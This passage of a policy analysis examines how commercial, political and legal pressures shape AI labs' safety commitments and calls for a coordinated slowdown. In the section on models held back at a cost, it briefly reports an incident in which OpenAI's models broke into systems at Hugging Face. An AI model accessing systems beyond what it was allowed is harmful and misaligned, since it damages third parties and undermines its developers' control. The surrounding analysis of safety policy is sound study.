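Computing is probably the heaviest commercial pressure, because companies order it years before they know whether they will want to slow down. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, concedes that it looks weird for OpenAI, which he runs, to buy "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion of cash. The commitments equal almost twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.8 billion. Anthropic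 can pay only if it grows a great deal or raises more money, and both are easier with better models.

By a rough estimate, though, Anthropic could afford a short delay. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter. If another quarter of growth at that rate depended entirely on one new model, holding the model back for three months would cost about $7.6 billion in sales, or 6% of the company's cash. Sharma wants boards to work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve any launch, so that they know whether they can afford to use their own safeguards.

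A company may find lost customers harder to replace than lost cash. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's new model, Astra, was impressive, though he also mentions claims that seasonal effects contributed. Prediction markets marked the company down about 4% on news of the slowdown, even though its revenue had grown almost half in three months.

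Owning shares also gives employees a reason to tolerate rapid development. Suppose an employee owns $2 million of stock and expects a three-month delay to lower the share price by 5%. The delay would cost the employee $100,000, as much as the annual pay cut that deterred the selfish engineer in the earlier example from resigning.

### Elections, growth and the armed forces

Politicians face similar short-term pressure. Suppose slowing AI development would reduce economic growth this year and remove a 5% chance of catastrophe spread evenly over the next ten years. A president with two years left in office would lose political support immediately, but only a fifth of the risk falls within that term. As a private person, the president would benefit from the lower risk for all ten years.

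This mismatch shrinks as the danger gets closer. If most of the risk lies in the next year, the current president will still be in office when it comes. A refusal to act must then have a cause other than impatience, such as disbelief in the danger or fear of a rival country.

Elections could also reward restraint, since most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted in June that Democrats were listening to growing populist discontent with AI. But voters notice lost income more easily than a disaster that was avoided. When Anthropic (2026) explained its rewritten safety policy in February, it said that the policy environment had "shifted toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth" and that safety had yet to gain traction at the federal level.

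Refusing military demands has already cost one AI company government business. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

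The company tells investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. It also warns of "political backlash" against its views on safety, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The dispute is good evidence that a government will punish a company for limiting how the government can use a model. It is weaker evidence about how a government would treat a company that developed models more slowly, since the Pentagon was not complaining about speed.

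### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Companies have tried to resist these pressures by making promises in advance. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

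This promise addressed a real problem, because in Roussel and colleagues' model a developer that is far behind has the most reason to be reckless, and OpenAI said it would drop out in roughly that position. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help, and would work out the terms case by case. A company that has spent years competing with a rival may struggle to conclude that the rival is safer.

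OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later presented the promise as part of a structure that gave the company good incentives. OpenAI also capped its shareholders' returns so that the hope of unlimited profit would not tempt it to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company.

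The principles Altman published in April 2026 leave out the promise to stop competing. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. Altman does expect "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such collaboration could lead to a joint pause.

Altman says OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, but he gives no reason for dropping this one. Euronews quotes an earlier blog post in which he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the answer was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes that has less reason to help a single project finish first. Commercial pressure could also explain the change, but this is a guess. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had not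 clearly withdrawn the promise.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs, depending on how dangerous its abilities are. In April 2025 the company added a clause about its competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to do four things:

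- confirm that the risks had really changed
- announce the adjustment publicly
- check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" (presumably than the rival's, though OpenAI doesn't finish the comparison).

Whether it is reasonable for a company to relax its rules because a rival has done so depends on the danger. A terrorist who wants help making a virus needs only one careless company, so a second one may add little to the risk. With loss of control, every badly aligned system is another chance of disaster. If one company had already created a 5% risk, a second company that added an independent 5% risk would nearly double the total, and five such companies would bring it to 23%.

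In a May 2026 post on how its practices fit new legal requirements, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach. It tightened its own requirements in announcements that summer, so there is still no obvious record of OpenAI using the permission in the clause.

### Anthropic's policy before and after 2026

Anthropic made a stronger promise and then explained more fully why it was weakening that promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original September 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

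Anthropic adjusted the details several times. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed a security standard in its ASL-3 safeguards so that companies meeting the standard no longer had to protect models from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that models at this level did not warrant that protection. That may be right, but the timing was convenient, since Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards that same month. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient."

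In February 2026, Anthropic changed the commitment itself. Its rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that some of them had been unilateral commitments in the old policy.

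Anthropic's explanation is "a collective action problem." If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The explanation is written evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment, although it did so through the expectation of careless rivals.

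Anthropic also had other reasons for changing its policy. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments were moving slowly. The strictest security it was considering might be impossible for one company to achieve, since the top standard is "currently not possible" according to a RAND report. But a company with no rivals could respond to all of these problems by waiting. They forced Anthropic to change its policy mainly because it would have fallen behind its rivals if it had waited.

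Anthropic could have kept the old promise in name by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that they were easy to meet. The company says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's intent. Admitting that a promise has become too hard to keep is better than quietly making it meaningless, but the public still gets a weaker promise.

The version in force since July 2026 still contains two promises to delay, so Mowshowitz's description of the result as "basically giving up on hard commitments" is a little too strong. Both promises concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that coincide with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress (roughly a doubling) probably caused by AI doing AI research.

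- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

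The second promise matches how a player should behave in an assurance game. Neither promise applies in a close race in which one competitor is careless, or merely secretive. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so such a race is probably the usual situation. Since April 2026 the policy has also said that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, but it doesn't require a pause.

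Anthropic has one useful check on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway. Sharma explains that its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on how little Anthropic adds to the risk from others, the board and an independent trust must also approve it.

### Testing time and release dates

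In April 2025 the *Financial Times* found that OpenAI had given testers less than a week to check a model and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI denied compromising on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that OpenAI's safety reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4.

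Shorter tests are not necessarily worse, since a computer can run some tests faster than a person. OpenAI says that automated evaluations can keep up with more frequent releases while experts continue to do deeper checks. But a test on an earlier version of a model, however fast, can miss a danger that appears in later training.

Some evidence about safety takes a long time to gather. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. In this case, the speed of development clearly weakened the safety evidence. It is harder to establish how much of that speed comes from competition, since a company without rivals would also want to sell better models.

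Insiders' accounts point to competition more directly. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo said that security staff at AI companies assume China could already steal their models if it really wanted to. Rodriguez adds in her summary that the companies avoid the measures that might work because these would slow them down against competitors. No one has measured this effect, but OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that stricter security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

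On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its framework. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days later.

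OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards for several weeks by then, so two days was less hasty than it sounds. The whole process took 27 days from the first public warning to release. The dates alone can't show whether OpenAI would have taken longer without competition from Anthropic and Google.

### Anthropic's stock listing

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. It sold about $81 billion of stock at $83 a share, and its market value was roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its owners now include members of the public, who can see daily what other investors think of its plans.

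Anthropic's prospectus devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, Nolan reports, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) also explains that the law requires the company to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But this duty doesn't specify how much profit the company should give up for safety.

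Anthropic's voting rules give it unusual protection from impatient investors. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on other matters put to all shareholders, so outside shareholders can't remove the directors for delaying a model. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Many of them have a great deal of money in the company.

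Outside shareholders who want to enforce the trust's terms will also struggle. Sharma reports that they must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power continuously for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Even if only half of a $1.75 trillion company's stock counted towards this total, they would need almost $90 billion of it.

The prospectus also gives investors reasons to expect Anthropic to move fast. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Yet Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan.

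Axios had suggested that Anthropic's public-benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. The stock rose 17% on its first day, which gives no sign of a large discount, but nobody knows how investors would have valued an ordinary company with the same business.

### Models held back at a cost

Less than a month after filing the prospectus, Anthropic did slow down alone by delaying the pretraining of its next model. A company driven only by investors would be unlikely to do this in the month of its listing. Amodei gives safety as the reason, but concern for reputation may also have contributed, because he had been asking the whole industry to slow down and would have looked insincere if Anthropic had given up nothing. The six-week delay also did limited harm to the business, because it did not take any existing product away from customers.

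OpenAI's restraint in August 2026 has more than one explanation. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and on August 18 its largest planned run was still on hold. These decisions followed an incident in which its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the victim was another company, OpenAI had to consider lawsuits and its reputation as well as safety.

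Astra is a clearer example because it played no part in that break-in. OpenAI paused work on it wherever security was inadequate, after finding problems in its own tests. This suggests that even a voluntary rule, if a company sets it in advance, can slow the company down before anyone outside is hurt.

A shortage of computing power is a poor explanation for these pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a fixed number of chips can do about 17% less of that work. A company that paused only because it was short of chips would not add this monitoring. OpenAI could, however, have used some of the chips freed by the pause to serve customers, which would have made the pause cheaper than it looks.

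Scarce computing is an even worse explanation for OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, a language model it announced in 2019, because OpenAI was hesitating to release the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and other people would pay to run the model once those were published. Altman says the company was unsure how the model would affect society. He now calls this "a misplaced worry", though he credits it with leading OpenAI to release models in stages. A false alarm can make it harder to act on the next warning, especially when the next delay costs far more.

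Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold that requires them, and says the cost was reasonable. The company doubts that the cost will remain reasonable at higher levels, where safeguards are more expensive and the temptation to wait for proof will be stronger.

Refusing the Pentagon's terms cost Anthropic more, and neither liability nor scarce computing power explains why it refused. Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demands, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Principle is the simplest explanation, though the refusal may also have pleased employees and customers who dislike surveillance. Anthropic gave up government business over how others could use its models, but it continued to build more powerful ones.

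## Attempts to slow down together

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms alone, but slowing the whole race requires several companies to give something up at the same time. People outside the industry were the first to ask for this. In a letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute proposed a six-month pause and asked governments to impose it if the laboratories refused. The laboratories carried on and no government stopped them. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, four months later. His actions are consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, in which he sincerely wanted everyone to stop but would rather race than stop alone, and also with wanting his rivals to wait while he caught up.

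The institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it, although all three had signed the 2023 warning about extinction. Unlike that warning, which required nothing of their companies, the prohibition would have ended the companies' main project.

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He writes that studying that year's weak models to learn how to align strong ones was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria." He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, even a selfish person would have reason to change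 their mind this way, because waiting is worthwhile only when it makes the launch safer.

### The employees' letter

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, soon published a post titled "Anthropic did not call for a pause". Both descriptions are fair, since Anthropic wanted the world to be able to pause but did not ask for a pause to begin. ControlAI itself demands worldwide restrictions on the development of powerful AI, not only on its deployment, according to *Alex Amadori's Shortform*.

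The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), also asked for the means to slow down. It asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and its signatories made no commitments of their own. One early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later.

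The signatories gave the reason that game theory would predict. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Leo Gao of OpenAI said in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief science officer. They understand the danger as well as anyone, and unlike junior engineers, who have no power over their employers' plans, they are among the few who could slow a leading project. Yampolskiy's original argument implies that they should simply have stopped, but they asked a government for help instead.

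John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters in an assurance game, where each side's restraint depends on confidence that the other will also hold back. A researcher at OpenAI who before July might only have guessed that people at Anthropic and Google shared their worries could afterwards see those people's names on the letter.

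OpenAI then supported the letter as a company. Its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that acceleration may become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world will need to pace it. Some employees wanted to go further. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) calls for easing off now and raises the concern that competition and the need to pay off debts are driving the two leading companies.

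### The September call and its answers

The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in early September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On September 12, Amodei published his three-step plan for pacing. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

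Sam Altman agreed within hours. He wrote that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks and would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk replied only "Dario is right", according to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction, and *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

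The replies are weaker evidence of restraint than they look, because a developer that secretly plans to race would also say that Dario is right. In the assurance game at the start of this report, a developer that races gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if the rival races too, so it wants its rival to believe in mutual restraint. Words can help companies that already trust each other reach an agreement, but they can't show which companies deserve trust. Altman's promise about evaluators is stronger evidence, because outsiders can check whether he keeps it and evaluators can see things that a company planning to cheat would want to hide. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November.

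President Trump rejected the idea. According to Grech, he said pacing would give China an advantage and, on September 14, called the premise a "sick conspiracy". He thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) called consensus in Washington on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year."

On September 29, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei says it also encouraged companies to take steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," which is close to the opposite of a slowdown. Open Magazine's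 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

### The proposals of November 30

In the sequel, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei asks for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI without human control of the process), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. The government could also block training or a release. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

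On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. The two went further than Amodei's plan in one respect, by warning that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

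These proposals leave most of the restraint until somebody else has acted:

| Call | What must happen before the main slowdown starts |
|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Governments help build the tools, then somebody decides to use them |
| Amodei, September | Companies in democracies agree on limits, with government help |
| Amodei, November | Congress passes a law |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Laboratories accept shared limits |

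By December 2, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen had found no new laws and no real enforcement. The clearest slowdown since September is Anthropic's six-week delay, along with a later schedule for releasing its frontier models. OpenAI's pauses came in August, after an accident and before Amodei's call. VandeHei and Allen mention no similar delay at any other company. They do report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

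Anthropic's delay fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that a company can gain from a small commitment to go slowly if its rivals respond. Anthropic's rivals have had only weeks to respond. The delay is shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require, although the two apply at different stages.

### Antitrust law

Companies that wanted to slow down together without waiting for Congress would face a legal problem, because antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to offer customers less. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported.

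Companies that agree to delay AI models can't easily defend the agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, an agreement to delay models could be illegal even if it made everyone safer.

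Asking for a law carries much less legal risk. In a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court held that competitors may lobby together even for rules that hurt their rivals. So executives who might break the law by agreeing on a release date among themselves can ask Congress to impose one. Public statements of support are probably closer to lobbying, so the subscribers' case should be hard to win unless they find a private agreement behind the statements.

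Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and suggests how to structure safety talks until Washington shows real leadership. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

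An agreement on pacing would be the most useful kind but also the most open to abuse. Companies can share test results and security warnings without much harm to customers, but pacing requires them to change when they train and release models. Executives who are legally allowed to discuss release dates could use the meetings to protect their profits.

### Whom a slowdown protects

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies would use regulation for their own benefit. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that makers of small custom models can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would earn that in less than seven hours at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up with annual sales of $100 million would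 spend half its revenue on compliance.

A law that covered only the most advanced models would avoid most of this problem. But safety advocates point out that people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards, so an exemption for small developers would leave that danger in place.

The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. In a newsletter about the article, *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because supervisors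 are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties.

A slowdown that froze everyone's position would help the leader most. Altman and Musk would like to overtake Anthropic, yet they also supported the idea, which is some evidence against the charge of capture. It is not conclusive, because they and Anthropic could all still gain at the expense of newcomers.

The details of Amodei's plan are better evidence. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he says that federal law should be a floor that states can exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from liability. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for one weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei's speed limit would also restrict the use of AI to improve AI, which he says has started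 at Anthropic and other companies.

On the other hand, some of Amodei's proposals serve Anthropic very well. Willison notes that Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. A crackdown could slow dangerous rivals, and it would also stop them from copying Anthropic's product cheaply. When a policy serves both safety and profit, an observer can't tell how much each motivated it.

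### Whether China would have to agree

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. His own figures suggest that he would need at least one of these to work. If each new model were delayed by 60 to 90 days, the delays would add up to a year after four to six generations. He says the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so if Chinese developers did not slow down at all, those delays could erase the whole American lead.

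The full 60 to 90 days is the worst case, and a company would lose less because it could keep working with its older models during the wait. Chinese developers who learn by copying American models would also slow down when there was less to copy. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways of restraining China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That seems right for the first few delays, but it doesn't show that the United States could delay by two years on its own.

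Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. He also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, and how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

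The public evidence on China's aims is mixed. The government's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. It set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but no date for superintelligence. One might expect a government in a desperate race to build superintelligence to concentrate its scarce chips on a few huge training runs instead. But the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek has said that its goal is AGI, and Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about a Chinese race are therefore more convincing for the state than for its companies. American companies, similarly, were pursuing superintelligence before the US government took an interest.

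The United States and China could reach an agreement before they trust each other. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei applauded. A hotline would not limit AI development, but it could keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. So far neither government has accepted a limit on its own developers, and the United States has done little to find out whether China would accept a mutual limit.

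### Why companies ask for a law

A company that wants to slow down and asks for a law may seem insincere, since nobody is forcing it to go fast. Amodei answers that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Voluntary restraint requires every company to comply. If five companies each had a 90% chance of keeping a promise to slow down, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all five kept it would be 59%.

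In both games at the start of this report, each company prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. A selfish company should therefore want a law that imposes mutual restraint, even if it would race without one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the law changes what is best for each company by punishing any company that races. In the assurance game, it mainly removes the fear that another company will race.

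The calls for a law support one part of Yampolskiy's argument, because they suggest that many builders think they would be better off if everyone slowed down. But they also count against the idea that self-interest is enough to sustain restraint, because the builders are asking someone else to make them do what they say is good for them, just as Olson's union members might vote for compulsory dues.

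A less flattering explanation is that supporting a law costs a company little when the law is unlikely to pass. If a slowdown would cost a company $10 billion, and its support raises the chance of a slowdown by one percentage point, the expected cost is $100 million. A company worth more than a trillion dollars might think that worth paying to appear responsible. Lobbying hard for a bill that was about to pass, or slowing down first, would be much stronger evidence of sincerity.

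The U.S. government could impose restraint if it wanted to. Parekh writes that in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. An American slowdown therefore depends mainly on whether the president and Congress want one. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither was rushing to act.

### How a pause could go wrong

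Even people who fear superintelligence sometimes oppose a pause because they expect it to go badly. Bostrom worries, among other things, that a temporary pause might never end and that new bioweapons might arrive while it lasts. His timing argument also implies that a pause can come too early. If governments paused while models were still too weak for researchers to learn much from them, they might lose patience and refuse to pause again when it mattered.

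A pause could also change who is in front, because careless companies would catch up if only careful ones obeyed it. The forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* predicts that work would move to places outside the agreement. Amodei has the same fear about authoritarian countries, which is one reason he prefers pacing to a pause.

Another problem, often called an overhang, is that chips and algorithms can keep improving during a ban on large training runs. Suppose that every year the supply of chips doubles and better algorithms double what each chip can achieve. After a two-year pause, the first new training run could be 16 times as powerful as the last one before the pause. Society would have had two more years to prepare, but would then face a much larger jump than any it had seen. A gradually rising limit on training runs would avoid the jump, as would a limit on chip production. Amodei's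 repeated short waits also carry less of this risk than one long pause.

Enforcing a worldwide ban could itself be dangerous. It would require an authority strong enough to inspect every country's data centres and punish powerful governments. Some opponents fear that such an authority could become a permanent tyranny. The danger depends on how much the authority would have to monitor. As long as the most advanced AI needs enormous data centres, inspectors could leave ordinary computers alone, but better algorithms would gradually make that harder.

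Advocates of a pause reply that most of these are arguments against a partial or careless pause. One advocate, replying to *AI pause will likely backfire*, says the prediction that work would move elsewhere simply assumes that arms control for AI is impossible. He wants governments to stop larger and more dangerous models immediately, as a first step towards a global moratorium. Another commenter asks whether a nuclear moratorium is possible, or likely, when the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and Israel all describe AI as a strategic technology they must have.

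A global pause would prevent the work from moving elsewhere, as the advocate says. But the first step would begin before the rest of the world had agreed, so the objection still applies to it. The longer a global agreement took, the more ground the careful countries would lose. A short national pause with a fixed end date would limit that loss.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns against treating today's politics as fixed. Its author thinks that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and that efforts on the scale required have many precedents. He is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and an international agreement, but less so about domestic regulation.

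## Evidence from other dangers and from experiments

The most successful precedent for restraint is probably the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports that the treaty's members have cut their emissions of these chemicals by more than 95%. He attributes this mainly to national self-interest, so the treaty is the best historical case for Yampolskiy's side of the argument.

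### Why America gave up CFCs

Refrigerators and spray cans used to contain chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Other researchers had recently linked ozone loss to skin cancer. American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned most uses of CFCs in them. Sunstein points out that people can easily imagine skin cancer and could give up spray cans with little trouble.

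During the negotiations of the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated what the treaty would be worth to the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | United States acts alone | Everyone joins the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |

By these figures the country would gain about 65 times what it spent even if no other country acted. Like Olson's shipping company with its lighthouse, it had reason to act alone. A similar study by the president's economic advisers helped settle an argument inside the Reagan administration in favour of strict controls.

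Acting alone, the United States would mostly have delayed the damage to the ozone layer. The agency expected the layer to shrink by 15.7% by 2050 and 50% by 2100 without controls, and by 10.4% and 49% if only the United States cut back. So a country can have good reason to hold back alone even when others will eventually cause nearly all the same damage, provided that the delay costs little and prevents harm in the meantime.

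The estimate is weaker evidence of self-interest than it appears. It includes more than five million skin cancer deaths that would occur by 2165 without controls, and nearly all the adults of 1987 will have died long before then. A worldwide study estimated that the treaty would prevent only 333,500 deaths by 2060. Sunstein concedes that the low discount rate behind the American figures implies some altruism, though only towards future Americans. But the treaty cost less than $90 for each American then alive, so it could be worthwhile even if each of them benefited only a little.

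### How companies and other countries came round

DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, at first dismissed the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer as speculation. It supported an international freeze in 1986, after American companies had made progress on substitutes. Sunstein thinks public relations and the hope of selling substitutes abroad probably both played a part. European officials suspected that American companies had developed substitutes in secret. Britain, whose main producer exported a lot of CFCs, resisted strict controls until that company also began to expect profits from substitutes.

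A ban can therefore be profitable for a company that is better than its rivals at making the replacement. Similarly, an AI company might lobby for strict safety rules if it had a safe way to build general AI and its competitors did not. So far, no company has a safe way to build superintelligence.

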